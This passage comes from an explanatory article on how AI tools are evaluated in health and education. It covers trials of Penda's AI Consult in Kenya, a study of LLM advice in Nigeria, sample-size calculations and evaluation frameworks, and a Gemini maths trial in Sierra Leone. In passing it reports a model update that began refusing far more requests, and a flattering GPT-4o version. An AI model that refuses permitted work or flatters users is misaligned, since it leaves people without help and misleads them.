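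Ten of the 18 authors worked at Penda and seven at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. OpenAI also paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis, so the study was far less independent than the IMF's evaluation office. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much this could have affected the result. The physicians often disagreed about whether a note contained an error (agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect), but random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one.

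A more serious problem is that the physicians could see only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end those who had it were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. A clinician who asked about a cough but didn't write down the answer would look careless to the physicians, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rate the notes, it found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. They suggest that this may be because clinicians had already revised their notes in response to a language model.

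The results also depended on management. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the AI, and the confidence interval included zero. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among clinicians without the tool, for whom the software recorded the alerts they would have seen.

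Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those whose clinician had the AI, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Only about 39% of patients answered, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### The randomised trial

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, in *Nature Medicine*), had patients' health as its main outcome. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had learned something from the AI would also apply that knowledge to her next patient. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had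 no role in the research. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Interviewers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each reported event.

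| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The researchers report the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's:

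(102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08

A ratio above 1 means that failure was more common with the AI. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues got 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjusted estimate favours the AI but is compatible with no effect. News reports differed in which result they gave. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) gave the raw failure rates, 2.2% and 2.0%, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

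### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The two groups of officers saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the AI saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the clinic with the effect of the AI. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

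| Invented figures: treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The AI cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic but appears to raise them overall, because most of the patients treated with it are at the clinic that sees sicker people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Differences between officers could have had a similar effect. In the raw figures, an officer who saw 300 patients counts ten times as much as one who saw 30, so one busy officer with many failures could raise her whole group's rate.

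The adjusted figure is more credible, because it was the trial's main analysis and the imbalance between clinics is easy to see. But it relies on only 196 failures spread over 103 officers, about two each. The estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but they aren't independent, because the statistical model calculated each clinic's estimate partly from the results of the others, which makes them look more alike.

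Missing patients could also affect the comparison. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. If a quarter of them had a treatment failure, the AI group would have had about 15 more failures and the control group about 7 more. That imbalance is about as large as the difference of eight between the groups' totals.

Another possible bias would instead make the trial understate the benefit of introducing AI Consult to clinicians who had never used it. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, and Penda has only a little over 100 clinical officers. If the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to groups again, about half of the control group had probably just spent up to 11 weeks using the tool. Korom and colleagues had found signs that clinicians learn from it, because the share of visits in which their first entries triggered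 a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If the control officers had learned in the same way, they would have performed better during the trial than clinicians who had never used the tool.

### Better notes but similar prescriptions

Six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits. With the AI, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. Chance is very unlikely to explain any of these differences.

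The researchers also measured specific decisions, and most showed no clear improvement. Officers with the AI handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of patients with a fever, compared with 46% in the control group, but that comparison covered only 315 patients and could have missed a moderate gain. The figures for high blood pressure are more informative because they cover 5,582 adults. Officers with the AI newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for officers without the AI, so there is no sign that the alerts helped find more cases. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the AI, more than the 4 cents per patient it cost to run the model.

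Among the 826 patients who answered a satisfaction survey, the median score was 4 in both groups, and 95% thought the consultation had been the right length. Patients never saw the alerts, and few can tell whether a diagnosis is right. Korom and colleagues found that patients whose clinician had prescribed an inappropriate medicine were less likely to go elsewhere for care (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Someone who leaves with an unnecessary antibiotic may feel well looked after. This is also a problem for the trial's main outcome, which partly depends on whether patients come back. If an AI led officers to prescribe fewer needless drugs, more patients might return dissatisfied, and some of them might count as treatment failures.

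The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases, so the officers seem to have ignored a lot of good advice. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, whereas in the earlier study most of the gain came after Penda started coaching. The result is an intention-to-treat effect, which includes cases where officers didn't follow the advice, so the effect of following the good advice could be larger.

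### How many patients a trial would need

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in every trial of this kind. Outcomes that researchers can easily attribute to the AI, such as the quality of a note, matter less to patients than outcomes such as death, which have many other causes. Serious outcomes are also rare in primary care, so detecting an effect on them takes a very large trial.

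Suppose that treatment fails for a share p₁ of patients without the AI and p₂ with it, and that each group has n patients. The standard error of the difference is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n)

Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.8 standard errors (for an 80% chance of detecting it, as in the deworming example), squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

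This formula treats patients as independent cases, but patients of the same officer have something in common. If she tends to miss pneumonia, she will miss it in several of them. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per officer and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients who see the same officer. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies a ρ of 0.0056. Even a correlation that small meant they needed 50% more patients than they would have if outcomes were uncorrelated.

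| Failure rate with AI, if 2.0% without | Patients per group, ignoring clustering | Total patients, allowing for clustering | Officers needed, at 90 patients each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 | 80 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 32,300 | 360 |
| 1.8% | 73,000 | 219,000 | 2,400 |

The researchers based their sample size on the first row. Allowing for the loss of 10% of patients raised the number needed from 6,900 to about 7,700, and they set a target of 9,000. The trial was therefore large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but few medical interventions work that well, and a tool that only comments on a clinician's notes was unlikely to.

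On the researchers' assumptions, Penda would need more officers to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, because enrolling more patients at the same clinics wouldn't be enough. Detecting that fall takes 10,800 independent patients per group. With 50 officers in each group, the data can't be equivalent to more than 50 ÷ 0.0056, or about 8,900, independent patients per group, however many patients each officer sees.

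Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospitalisations and deaths. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public it would need about 139,000. The formula gives about 63,000 patients per group, or 125,000 in total, to detect a fall in the rate of hospitalisation and death from 0.37% to 0.28%, before allowing for clustering. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

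### A small benefit or none?

AI Consult may improve patients' health, but by too little for this trial to detect. The 2025 ratings support this interpretation. If every treatment failure resulted from a clinician's error, and reducing errors by 13% reduced failures by 13%, failures would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. A trial would need about 42,600 patients per group to detect that change, and Agweyu and colleagues had about 4,700. Even if the tool worked as well as the ratings suggest, the trial would probably have missed the benefit. By the same argument, the adjusted estimate of a 23% fall is probably too high.

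Some benefits also take longer than two weeks to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, the boy might have recovered from his cold within days and counted as a success in a trial like this one, with the defect undetected.

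The other interpretation is that better-rated decisions make little difference to health when most patients would recover anyway. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, said in the University of Birmingham's statement that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up with little treatment. Figures from the two studies fit this. The 2025 results imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits to clinicians without the AI, yet only 2% of patients in the trial's control group had a treatment failure. Nearly all the errors physicians find in the notes must therefore cause no harm within 14 days, or cause harm that nobody records.

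It is also possible that the decisions improved less than the notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria:

1. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A physician then examined and treated the same patient without using either plan.
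4. The physician later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

The health workers said the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points (interval from 4 points lower to 2 points higher). The AI led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions, and the health workers did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

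Abaluck and colleagues also sent notes on 59 patients to academic physicians who had never met the patients. These reviewers thought the AI had reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients put the reduction at 4 points, which could have been due to chance. A reviewer who sees only the notes can't know about a symptom that the health worker failed to ask about. Penda's raters had the same limitation, so their ratings may also have overstated how much the AI improved care.

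This evidence is also limited because the 59 patients were not a random sample, the AI never affected anyone's treatment, and the physicians on site were not necessarily right. Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians, who had more training, saw more value in the extra treatment that the AI recommended. The benefit of lowering blood pressure takes years to appear, so neither the Nigerian laboratory tests nor a 14-day follow-up in Kenya could show who was right.

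### Data that could decide between them

A trial of high-risk patients would help more than a larger trial of the same kinds of patients. If 10% of high-risk patients had a treatment failure and the AI cut that by a quarter, to 7.5%, a trial would need about 2,000 patients per group before allowing for clustering, compared with 10,800 for the same proportional reduction from 2.0%. If the AI made no difference even to high-risk patients, it would be hard to argue that it was preventing many failures among everyone else. Researchers should choose the patients by age and by the vital signs that a nurse records on arrival, not by whether the AI raises a red alert. The alert depends on what the officer writes, and using AI Consult changes what officers write.

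To find out whether the decisions really improved, Penda could have a second clinician examine a random sample of patients soon after their visit, as the physicians did in Kano. For patients with high blood pressure, researchers could measure blood pressure again a year later in both groups. Only 59 newly diagnosed patients started treatment in the 2025 trial, so this comparison would need many more patients or clinics.

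Agweyu and colleagues have promised to release, within a year of publication, the ratings and outcomes for the 2,000 visits that the panel reviewed. Anyone could then check whether treatment failed more often after visits with poor ratings. If it did not, the ratings would be a poor surrogate for patients' health. But at a failure rate of about 2%, the 2,000 visits would include only around 40 failures. Clinicians also make more mistakes with complicated cases, which are more likely to turn out badly whatever the clinician does, so a link between poor ratings and failure wouldn't prove that the mistakes had caused the failures.

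Penda has to decide whether to keep using the tool before anyone has these answers. If the tool prevented one treatment failure per 1,000 visits, each failure prevented would cost $40 in model fees, at 4 cents a patient. Clinicians' time could cost much more. In the 2025 rollout, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 without it, although in the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups. If the alerts add three minutes to each visit, a busy clinic would see fewer patients. The trial did not measure what happens to people who give up waiting.

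## Testing AI advice while the AI keeps changing

Agweyu and colleagues tested a tool built on GPT-4o in mid-2025. By the time they published their results in 2026, anyone building the same tool would have chosen a newer model. A good trial of an AI adviser can therefore give an accurate estimate for a product that nobody offers any more. Deworming tablets, by contrast, contain the same drug as in 1998, so the Kenyan deworming results still describe what a charity would hand out now.

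### What makes an AI tool hard to evaluate

Economists describe planned randomised controlled trials (RCTs) in public registries. According to the Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), trials involving AI are on track to make up one in five registered trials, up from one in thirty less than four years ago. The share is lower in poorer countries but rising just as fast. The figures come from a search for terms such as "chatbot" and "machine learning", so they may include trials that only used AI to analyse data.

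The AI trials with usable dates were planned to last 11.3 months on average. Leading companies announce flagship models often enough that a trial of that length spans more than three generations. Companies also change models without renaming them. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who had measured how AI affects people's performance. One had designed a study around a model that could run code, and later found the same model refusing far more requests. Paskov and colleagues point out that an update need not spoil the comparison if everyone gets it at once. The trial then measures the effect of having a changing system over those months, not of any one version.

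The control group changes too, because people in it can start using AI. More than a third of the owners in the Kenyan business trial already used ChatGPT every week. Suppose that a farming chatbot raises income by £100 a year compared with no AI, and that any general-purpose assistant would do the same. If 10% of the control farmers use such an assistant, a trial will measure a gain of £90. If the trial starts two years later, when 60% of them do, it will measure £40, although the chatbot is as good as before. The £40 is the right figure for a charity deciding whether to pay for the chatbot, but it is too low as an estimate of what AI has done for farmers.

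Researchers can try to keep the control group away from AI. The specialists suggested blocking websites, lending people restricted laptops, and letting participants admit afterwards, without penalty, that they had used AI. These measures work for an afternoon in a laboratory but are hard to enforce over several months. The better they work, the less the control group resembles people outside the trial.

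Cost is the other difficulty. AI makes digital tools cheaper to build, but it hasn't made trials much cheaper, and funders often cap evaluation at a share of a project's budget. Under a 10% cap, a tool that costs $1 million to build gets $100,000 for evaluation, while one that costs $50,000 gets $5,000, which won't pay for a sizeable survey. It would make more sense to base the evaluation budget on how many people will use the tool, since a cheap tool can harm as many people as an expensive one.

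### A health helpline at four levels

By testing AI tools in cheaper ways first, funders can avoid wasting money on trials of tools that don't work. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, proposes four levels of evaluation: model, product, user and impact. The Agency Fund, which funds and helps build such tools, developed the framework, and J-PAL and the Center for Global Development have joined in proposing it.

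Abrol and colleagues' example at the first level is an AI helpline for pregnant women. Evaluators collect typical questions, write ideal answers, and score the AI's answers out of five each for relevance, empathy and completeness. When a woman reported a headache, vomiting and trouble seeing, the AI offered to connect her to a nurse and scored 14 out of 15. When a woman asked whether it was normal to be always hot and itchy, it reassured her, told her to seek help if this went on, and scored 12. But itching in pregnancy can be a sign of a liver condition that endangers the baby, and none of the three scores measures safety. Abrol and colleagues tell funders to ask separately for the rate of unsafe answers, which an average score can hide. They also recommend repeating the tests, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

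They illustrate the other levels with other tools, but the helpline can go through all four. The figures below are invented.

| Level | Question | Result for the helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI behave as intended? | It refers 96 of 100 test messages that describe danger signs to a nurse |
| Product | Do people use it as intended? | 3,000 of the 10,000 women offered it ask a health question |
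| User | Does it change what people think, feel or do? | Among users with danger signs, 60% reach a clinic within a day, compared with 40% of similar women in a randomised control group |
| Impact | Does it improve health, and at what cost? | Three fewer women in 10,000 have a serious complication |

The last row follows from the two above it. If 5% of the 10,000 women develop danger signs, and 30% of those 500 use the helpline, it has 150 users. It gets 20% of them, or 30 women, to a clinic who would not otherwise have gone in time. If treatment prevents a serious complication in one in ten of those 30, the helpline prevents three complications. At $1 for each woman offered it, the helpline costs about $3,300 per complication prevented, which might be well worth paying. But if 1% of women have such a complication without the helpline, a trial would need about 1.7 million women in each group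 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An evaluator would have to settle for the third level and rely on medical evidence that reaching a clinic quickly helps.

That step also depends on the clinic. In *Bringing implementation science to AI*, IDinsight, a research and advisory organisation that works on social programmes, objects that the framework follows the user and neglects everyone else whose work affects the result. A woman may follow the helpline's advice and find no nurse on duty. IDinsight recommends checking before the impact trial that staff, supplies and record systems can cope with the extra patients. Otherwise, if the trial finds no effect because the clinic is short of beds, a funder might blame the AI.

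The framework requires the last level. Abrol and colleagues argue that without randomised evaluations, funders risk paying for products that feel helpful but aren't. Their example is Letrus, a Brazilian platform that uses AI to comment on pupils' essays. In a randomised trial, pupils who used it scored higher on national writing tests, and the state of Espírito Santo then expanded it to all its schools.

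### The UK government's guidance

The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) covers how to evaluate whether an AI system improves a public service, not how to test the technology itself. It advises officials to consider a randomised trial first, because a department that controls the logins can decide who uses the system and when. It also advises them to describe exactly what the comparison group uses, record which model they tested, and run quick evaluations while the tool is still changing. They should run a full evaluation once everyone has the tool, and repeat it if the tool changes substantially.

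This is sensible advice, though the guidance doesn't say how much change counts as substantial. It also lists a stable intervention among the conditions for a trial, a condition many AI tools wouldn't meet.

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples shows how easily a process measure can mislead. A department gives half of its grant officers an AI system that flags possible fraud, and each half assesses 20,000 applications. Officers with the AI reject 10% of applications and the others reject 5%, but the share of rejections overturned on appeal is the same in both groups. According to the guidance, this suggests that the extra rejections did not harm honest applicants. But the officers with the AI rejected twice as many applications, so twice as many of their rejections were overturned. If appeals overturn 10% of rejections, the officers without the AI wrongly rejected at least 100 people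 and the officers with it at least 200. The AI may still be worth using because it also stopped more ineligible claims, but the department would need to weigh that benefit against the additional wrongful rejections.

### Are trials too slow?

Oliver Hanney, in *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, expects many AI trials to produce a useful but very specific finding that is irrelevant by the time a journal publishes it, perhaps five years later. His larger complaint is that trials can't answer the questions that matter most to poor countries, such as what happens to call-centre jobs in the Philippines if AI can do the work. Comparing one group of workers with another won't show what happens to a whole export industry. Hanney wants economists to spend more time on models of the whole economy and on informed speculation, even if the results are sometimes wrong. He isn't against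 trials of particular tools, and he and four others wrote the Center for Global Development's proposals for improving them.

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Iqbal Dhaliwal and Michael Hou of J-PAL list earlier technologies that disappointed, including One Laptop Per Child, text messages reminding patients to take their medicine, and smokeless stoves. They want evaluations to run while governments and charities expand AI programmes. Chatbots are harder to evaluate than stoves because a chatbot may have changed by the time the results arrive.

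IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes a compromise:

1. Wait until the tool has settled down, and run a trial against a control group that does not have it.
2. Use A/B tests to compare each new version with the one before, on the same outcomes if possible and on surrogates if not.
3. Add the gains to the first result for a rough estimate of the current effect.
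4. Run a new trial with a new control group when the product, its users or their alternatives have changed too much.

The third step involves a strong assumption, as IDinsight acknowledges. Suppose that the first trial of a maths tutor finds a gain of 0.20 SD, and two A/B tests add 0.03 and 0.02. Meanwhile, pupils without the tutor have started using free chatbots, so the original version would now give its users an advantage of only 0.05 SD over them:

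effect now = first trial + gains in A/B tests − fall in the first version's advantage

0.20 + 0.03 + 0.02 − 0.15 = 0.10

Simple addition would have given 0.25. No number of A/B tests would reveal the error, because everyone in them has the tutor. A developer could get some warning by regularly asking people who don't use the product what they use instead.

### The eight-week trial in Sierra Leone

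A trial need not take years. Google ran one with Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for education, and they reported it in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The researchers registered the trial in September 2025, completed it in December and published it the following May. It tested Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that is meant to lead pupils through a problem with questions instead of giving them the answer. The researchers randomly chose half of 48 maths classes in 12 schools to use the feature in two of their four weekly lessons. Teachers planned the lessons, and pupils worked in pairs on a shared device. Every teacher had the same training before the draw, and many taught classes in both groups. The company that wrote and scored the tests did not know which classes had used Gemini.

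| Method | Effect on maths scores in SD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 0.22 | −0.05 to 0.48 |
| Adjusted for earlier scores | 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.49 |
| Change in scores since the first test | 0.32 | 0.03 to 0.60 |

The main text gives only the 0.26. In their analysis plan, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Mathematics*, written before they saw the results, Ogando Portela, Valdés Aspillaga and Khawar had promised to treat the first two rows together as the main result. Adjusting is reasonable because the classes with Gemini started about 0.17 SD behind. All three estimates also point the same way. But the true effect is probably smaller than 0.26, for the same reason as in the Kenyan business trial. With so few classes, only an estimate above about 0.23 could have been statistically significant.

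In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, a post on Google DeepMind's website, Ghahramani (2026) describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks. The conversion assumes that pupils in poorer countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year. On the same scale, the lower end of the confidence interval equals about two months of progress.

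The gain also varied by starting level and grade. Pupils who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and those who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Grade 8 classes gained 0.35 SD, while grade 7 classes with Gemini did 0.08 SD worse than those without it. The grade 7 result comes from only 16 classes, too few to establish harm, but it's a reason not to assume the average gain applies to younger pupils.

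The trial was quick partly because data collection ended on 10 December, a few days after the last lessons, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2026), the economists' register that lists the trial. The researchers haven't reported a later test, so nobody knows whether the pupils remembered the maths the following year. A lead can disappear within a year, as it did for the Tennessee pre-school children.

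The trial also can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the tablets, working with a partner or the excitement of something new, because pupils in the other classes had ordinary lessons without any of these. A control group that used the same tablets with ordinary maths software would have shown how much of the gain came from the AI. Each school also had a field monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems. The gain might shrink if a ministry ran the programme without one, as the gain from Kenya's contract teachers did when the government ran that programme. The report also doesn't give the cost per pupil.

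Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro on 18 November, about six weeks into the trial. The researchers allowed the change because an ordinary school would have got the new model too. All the classes using Gemini switched together, so the comparison with the other classes remained fair. But with only one test at the end, the trial can't show which model helped more.

### Designs for a tool that keeps changing

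Randomly choosing who gets access gives the clearest comparison, but this is becoming harder as people in control groups find AI elsewhere. If everyone already has the tool, the UK guidance suggests randomly choosing who gets encouragement or training to use it. As in the IMF studies, a small difference in uptake requires a much larger sample. If encouragement raises use from 40% to 60%, the trial needs 25 times as many people as one that moves use from nobody to everybody. This design also measures the effect only on people who use the tool because they were encouraged, and they may benefit less than enthusiasts who would use it anyway.

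A developer could instead keep a small random group without the tool permanently. With a million users, a group of 10,000 would be enough to detect an average effect of about 0.03 SD. This would correct the error in the maths tutor example, because the group without the tutor would continue to show how its users would have done without it. But the developer can't stop the group from using a rival product, and if the tool works well, withholding it will be hard to justify. Giving the group access after two years and drawing a new one would be fairer, but the developer would then lose the comparison beyond two years.

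Researchers could also ask the AI company to keep one version unchanged until the trial ends, as some of the specialists in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested. The result would be easy to interpret, but it would describe a version that users may never see again. Researchers could instead test a rule for updating the tool, such as "switch to the newest model once it passes the safety tests". The Sierra Leone researchers did something close to this by letting Google's normal updates go ahead. A charity that follows the same rule can still use the result after the model changes.

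The weakness is that a trial contains very few updates. If three in a row have helped, a funder who started with no idea how often updates do harm should still put the chance that the next one will be harmful at about one in five, however many people took part. An average over the whole trial can also hide a bad update that users had for only a few days, like the flattering version of GPT-4o. Randomly assigning each update, so that some users stay on the old version for a while, would help to catch bad ones.

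The Center for Global Development also recommends a third group, an idea it takes from the economist John List. One group gets the best version, one gets a version that a government could afford to give everyone, and one gets neither. Adding the third group means the trial needs more people, particularly to detect a difference between the two versions. It's also easy to choose the wrong cheap version, because model prices keep falling. The expensive model may be affordable by the time the programme expands, while a field monitor in every school will cost as much as before. In a trial like the one in Sierra Leone, the third group should therefore have the same model as the first group but no monitor.

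Researchers could also publish results sooner. The Center for Global Development proposes a registry where they would post results before writing a paper, including mid-trial results, and record failed pilots. It suggests prizes for reporting failures, since researchers have little other reason to report them. Posting mid-trial results can lead to false positives if researchers also use them to decide when to stop. If a tool does nothing and researchers check five times, stopping at the first statistically significant result, they will report an effect in about 14% of trials instead of 5%. They can avoid this by fixing the end date beforehand or by setting a stricter threshold for each check. The Sierra Leone team added a link to the full report to its registry entry in May 2026, 11 days after the date on the report. The entry lists the data as not publicly available, so outsiders can't yet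 check the analysis.
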